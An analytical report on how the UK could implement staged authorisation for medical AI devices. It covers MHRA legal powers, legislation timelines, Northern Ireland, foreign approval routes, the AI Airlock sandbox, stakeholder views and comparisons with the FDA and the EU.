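In March 2025 the government also accepted all 15 recommendations on medical AI from the Regulatory Horizons Council, a body that advised ministers on regulating new technology, according to HTN's *Government accepts 15 recommendations on the regulation of AI* (2025). The Council had reported in November 2022 and waited more than two years for an answer, while the Commission waited 26 days. The MHRA published its draft device regulations 14 months after the government accepted the Council's recommendations, and they are still not in force. Acceptance seems to be a fair guide to what the government wants,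 but it does not reliably show when the changes will happen.

The NHS is also in the middle of a reorganisation. In March 2025 the government announced that it would abolish NHS England and move its work into the Department of Health and Social Care. The roadmap may therefore have to give tasks to teams that are about to move or shrink.

### What the MHRA could do now

The main legal obstacle is that the MHRA does not approve most devices before they go on sale, so there is no approval that it could limit to five hospitals, extend to fifty or withdraw. Some of the proposal could still go ahead under existing law.

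The MHRA could use guidance to make clinical investigations more like a provisional stage. It could publish a standard design for studies of AI in ordinary care, and approved bodies could say in advance what results they would want. This would help the X-ray reader's maker to plan, but it would not remove the gap between the end of the study and certification. If the study ended in June and the approved body took nine months to issue a certificate, the hospitals would have to stop using the reader until March.

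The NHS could also stage its own purchases, for example by buying a certified reader for five hospitals and checking the results before buying it for more. That needs no legislation, but it would only slow the rollout of a product that the law already allows on the market. It could not bring an uncertified product to patients sooner, and private clinics could ignore it.

Exceptional use authorisation comes closest to what the Commission wants, but a product qualifies only if there is a need for it. The MHRA can explain that test in guidance but can't replace it with a test of whether a model looks promising.

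The early access service that the MHRA was planning in 2025 doesn't fill the gap yet, because it still needs a legal basis. The agency's slides for the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2025) list a statement of policy intent on early access among the work it had already delivered, but that statement doesn't allow any company to sell anything.

### What needs regulations, and what may need an Act

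The Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021 lets ministers amend the 2002 Regulations without a new Act. New regulations could exempt a provisional product from UKCA marking, on conditions set by the MHRA. For the X-ray reader, the conditions might specify the hospitals, patients and software version. The regulations would also have to cover fees, expiry and appeals, and make it an offence to supply the product outside its conditions.

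The 2021 Act limits how ministers can use this power. Their overriding objective must be to safeguard public health, and they must consider the safety and availability of devices and whether the UK is an attractive place to develop and supply them. If the regulations could affect safety, ministers must also believe that the benefits outweigh the risks. That test would be easier to meet for a scheme with few patients and firm stopping rules than for one that let companies supply hundreds of hospitals while evidence was still being collected.

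Conditions on hospitals would be harder to put into law than conditions on companies. The UK government is responsible for device law, but Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own health services. Legally requiring every hospital to have a radiologist read each image might therefore need action by several governments. It would be simpler to put the condition on the manufacturer, which would be allowed to supply only hospitals that had agreed to have a radiologist read every image, and would have to stop supplying any that failed to do so.

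The scheme may also need an Act, depending on how ambitious it is. A narrow exemption for a few products would resemble exceptional use, which the 2002 Regulations already allow, so ministers could probably create it under their existing powers. Requiring an MHRA licence for every new medical AI model would be a much bigger change. The government has tabled an amendment to its Health Bill that would add powers to the 2021 Act for a future device licensing regime, and the MHRA describes these powers as the regime's legal foundation. This suggests the government doesn't want to rely on the 2021 Act as it stands for full licensing.

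The amendment would only give ministers the power to create a licensing system through later regulations. The MHRA also wants specific technical, administrative or minor changes to become law unless Parliament objects, with less consultation. Creating staged authorisation would surely be too significant for that route. But once the scheme existed, the quicker route might suit small corrections, such as changing the form in which companies report their results.

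Some related reforms probably need an Act whatever happens to the Health Bill. These include extending the scheme to basic AI scribes, if they remain outside the definition of a medical device, and creating a permanent state fund for patients harmed by provisional products. Parliament passed an Act in 1979 to set up payments for people severely disabled by vaccines, and a fund for AI would raise similar questions about who qualifies and how much they get. The 2021 Act already provides for financial penalties as an alternative to prosecution, so fines may need less new law.

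The current device reforms show how long new regulations can take. The MHRA closed its consultation on them in November 2021 and published the draft on 8 May 2026. An industry survey on the costs and benefits will inform the official impact assessment, according to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations*. Emergo by UL's *MHRA publishes draft statutory instrument* says members of the World Trade Organization must have at least 60 days to comment before ministers lay the draft in Parliament. The regulations take effect six months after approval, with transition periods of up to three years for most devices and five for diagnostic tests on samples such as blood.

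Staged authorisation could move faster because it would be a smaller piece of legislation. Suppose the government starts a three-month consultation in April 2027, takes six months to write the regulations, and needs four more for the trade notification and Parliament. If the regulations take effect six months after that, the scheme would start in November 2028. This assumes that nothing goes wrong and that ministers don't have to wait for the Health Bill.

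### Northern Ireland

The government has promised to implement the recommendations across the UK, but under its post-Brexit agreement with the EU, EU device law applies in Northern Ireland. A UKCA mark alone isn't enough to sell a device there, and a British provisional permission wouldn't be either. A company could be allowed to supply its X-ray reader to a hospital in Liverpool but not to one in Belfast.

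The Belfast hospital could join a clinical investigation under EU rules. The MHRA can also authorise exceptional use in Northern Ireland, but again only in the interest of public health or patients' health. Neither route would allow a product to be supplied routinely just because it looks promising.

EU law offers a partial substitute. When certifying a device, a notified body may restrict its use to certain groups of patients or require the manufacturer to carry out specific studies after it goes on sale. It could, for example, certify the reader only for adults and require a study of missed cancers. The company would still need enough evidence for a certificate before selling the device, so patients in Belfast might get many of the safeguards of staged authorisation but not the early access.

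Northern Ireland already has stricter rules for some of the products that worried the Commission, because it applies EU law, which puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in at least Class IIa. So a symptom checker that its maker could self-declare as Class I in Great Britain would usually need an outside check in Northern Ireland, unless transitional rules for older products covered it.

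### How a foreign approval could bypass the provisional stage

A provisional stage in Great Britain could hold back only products that have no other route to the British market. Britain already accepts CE marks, and 15 days after the government accepted the Commission's recommendations, the MHRA announced that it planned to accept CE marks indefinitely. According to Hill Dickinson, the draft regulations would also introduce an International Reliance Pathway, under which British approval could draw on a foreign regulator's decision. The MHRA's 2030 strategy includes more such routes, and *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026) names the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) among the regulators the MHRA would trust.

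Suppose two companies make similar AI tools for reading X-rays. One enters the British provisional stage and may supply only five hospitals, while the other gets a CE certificate from a notified body in the Netherlands and may supply every hospital in Great Britain. If the provisional stage were a burden, the first company would get a CE certificate too.

In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a CE mark for ChestLink, which reports on chest X-rays without a radiologist when it classifies them as normal with high confidence. Under British device law, a similar product could go on sale without a provisional stage, although separate rules on medical radiation might still require a trained person to evaluate each image.

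As long as these routes stay open, staged authorisation can work only as an offer for products that would otherwise need a certificate. A company without the evidence for a certificate could reach some patients early in return for closer supervision. A company that already has one could ignore the scheme. According to IMDRF, the MHRA told other regulators in September 2025 that it wanted the UKCA route to focus on innovative products such as medical AI, alongside new reliance routes. An optional scheme fits that aim, but it fits less well with the hope that staging would add a check on products already allowed on the market.

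The government could close the gap by making every new AI model go through the provisional stage, wherever it was approved. But that would contradict the plan to accept CE-marked devices without another British review, and foreign companies would complain. The NHS could instead set the same conditions for all suppliers. For example, it could buy any new X-ray reader for only a few hospitals at first, even if the device had a CE mark. For many products this would probably work nearly as well as a legal restriction, because the NHS is by far the biggest British customer.

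### The AI Airlock as a testing ground

The MHRA is likely to try out parts of staged authorisation in its sandbox, the AI Airlock. The Airlock's pilot began in 2024 with five technologies, including a monitoring service from Newton's Tree. Phase 2 ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and took seven technologies from 51 applicants, including tools for cancer diagnosis, rare eye diseases and obesity. The MHRA used them to study how to define and test what a generative product is for, how to manage changes, and how to evaluate AI for diagnostic tests on patient samples.

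As a tool proves reliable, people may trust it more and check it less, so the MHRA concluded that manufacturers need ways to monitor the human review as well as the device. This would affect the conditions the MHRA writes for a provisional product. For example, a condition that a radiologist must check every answer would be incomplete unless someone also measured how well the radiologist was checking in the sixth month.

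Phase 2 also found that generative tools can change their behaviour significantly without an explicit change to their design. A permission tied to a version number could still apply after such a change, because the X-ray reader might still be labelled version 3.2. The conditions should require regular tests of what the software does, as well as a record of which version is running.

The participants repeatedly found that statistical significance isn't the same as clinical importance. With enough X-rays, a fall in accuracy could be statistically significant even if it was too small to matter to patients, while a dangerous fall might not be significant if there were few X-rays. Conditions for widening or ending permission should therefore start from how many extra missed cancers would be unacceptable.

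Phase 3 opened for applications on the day the government responded, with the first participants due to be selected in November 2026. It focuses on monitoring and managing devices once they are in use. Alastair Denniston, the Commission's chair, told Healthcare Today that this was an early sign that the Commission's approach was being put into practice "from day one".

That is fair for continuous monitoring, but less so for staged authorisation. Phase 3 can show whether hospitals and companies can spot a decline in the performance of a deployed X-ray reader. Its announced themes don't include deciding when an uncertified reader is good enough for its first patients, or when its use should expand from five hospitals to fifty. According to HTN, the Commission also wanted regulators to use sandboxes to develop and test safe ways of deploying AI. A later round of the Airlock could do this with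 a few real products, perhaps at the Manchester hospital trust or in London, where the MHRA has new partnerships.

Money will limit how much the Airlock can do. The Department of Health and Social Care is giving it £1.2 million a year from 2026 to 2029. If each year's group had seven products, that would be about £170,000 per product, including the cost of running the programme. This is enough for workshops, simulations and some analysis, but not for five hospitals to supervise seven unproven products and follow up their patients.

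The MHRA announced a separate sandbox for mental health technologies on 23 November in *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026). The sandbox will explore how to evaluate and regulate the safety approaches in these products. These products are a useful test for staged authorisation because people often use mental health apps at home, where no clinician is watching and a limit on hospital sites would have no effect.

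### What companies and professional bodies want

Companies mostly want a predictable route to authorisation. The maker of the X-ray reader has to tell its investors how long the provisional stage will last and how many cancers the hospitals need to see before it ends. The MHRA could publish standard requirements for common types of product while keeping some discretion for unusual ones.

In its June response to the Commission's evidence, techUK asked for fewer repeated checks. It proposed "once-assessed unlock-access", which means that when one part of the NHS has checked a product, other parts accept the result. Its model was the Innovator Passport, an NHS scheme for sharing such assessments. techUK also wanted a simpler single point of entry to the regulators.

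This conflicts with the Commission's own argument for staging, which is that AI may perform differently in each hospital. The conflict is smaller if hospitals share only the checks that will give the same answers everywhere, such as those on the company's cyber security and data protection policies. Each hospital still needs to check that the reader works with its own scanners. Suppose the shared checks take ten days of staff time and the local ones take five. For fifty hospitals, the work would take 750 days if each did every check itself, but 260 if the shared checks were done once.

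Matt Westmore, chief executive of the Health Research Authority, said after the government's response that the authority wants research and regulatory rules to stay "clear, proportionate and connected". For staged authorisation, a connected system would mean one application covering both the MHRA's permission and any ethics approval. Otherwise a company could get provisional permission and still be waiting for ethics approval months later.

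Radiologists have been broadly supportive. In *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation*, the Royal College of Radiologists promises to support doctors' training in AI and to influence national policy. According to Robinson, Henrietta Hughes, the Commission's deputy chair, particularly welcomed the commitments on monitoring, patient involvement and redress.

Much of the praise for the October response came from people who helped write the recommendations or will have to carry them out, so it is weak evidence that the plan will work. The more useful criticism is about what is missing. For example, Medical Protection complained about product liability, and Jennifer Dixon expressed doubts about the NHS's capacity. New device regulations alone would not fix either problem.

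### Would UK patients really be first?

The September press release presented staged authorisation as a way to give UK patients world-first access to promising AI. That looks too optimistic for medical AI in general, because other countries already have ways to get new products to patients early. It could well happen for individual products, though. For example, a small company in Leeds with a good relationship with its local hospital might be glad to start there.

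The FDA had authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices by 2025, most of them by comparing the product with a similar one already on the market. In January 2026 it relaxed its guidance on software that supports clinicians' decisions, so more of these products can reach doctors without FDA review. Because those products do not have to wait for review in the US, Britain cannot offer them a faster route to market.

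The FDA also has a version of early supervised access. In December 2025 it announced a pilot called TEMPO for digital devices that help manage chronic conditions, such as high blood pressure, back pain and depression. Companies in the pilot can offer a device before the FDA has authorised it, while they collect and report data from real use. The FDA planned to choose up to about ten companies in each of four clinical areas.

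TEMPO could start quickly because it didn't need new legislation. The FDA agreed not to enforce certain requirements against the companies taking part. The MHRA could in theory do something similar, but the product would still be technically unlawful, and hospitals might reasonably worry about their legal position if a patient were harmed. Britain's route through regulations is slower but would give everyone more legal certainty.

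The EU has been the more cautious competitor. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to its device law, including quicker assessment of breakthrough devices and more use of sandboxes. The European Parliament and the member states had to agree to the proposal. A faster route to a CE mark would also benefit British patients, because Britain accepts the mark, but it would give companies less reason to use a British provisional stage.

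Britain could still be the first country with a national scheme that gives many kinds of new medical AI a formal provisional status. To get the products first as well, it would have to attract companies that can sell to the much larger American market. A company would earn little from a provisional product in five NHS hospitals, so it would probably come for the evidence gathered there. That evidence would be worth more if the FDA and European notified bodies accepted it, but British legislation can't require them to.
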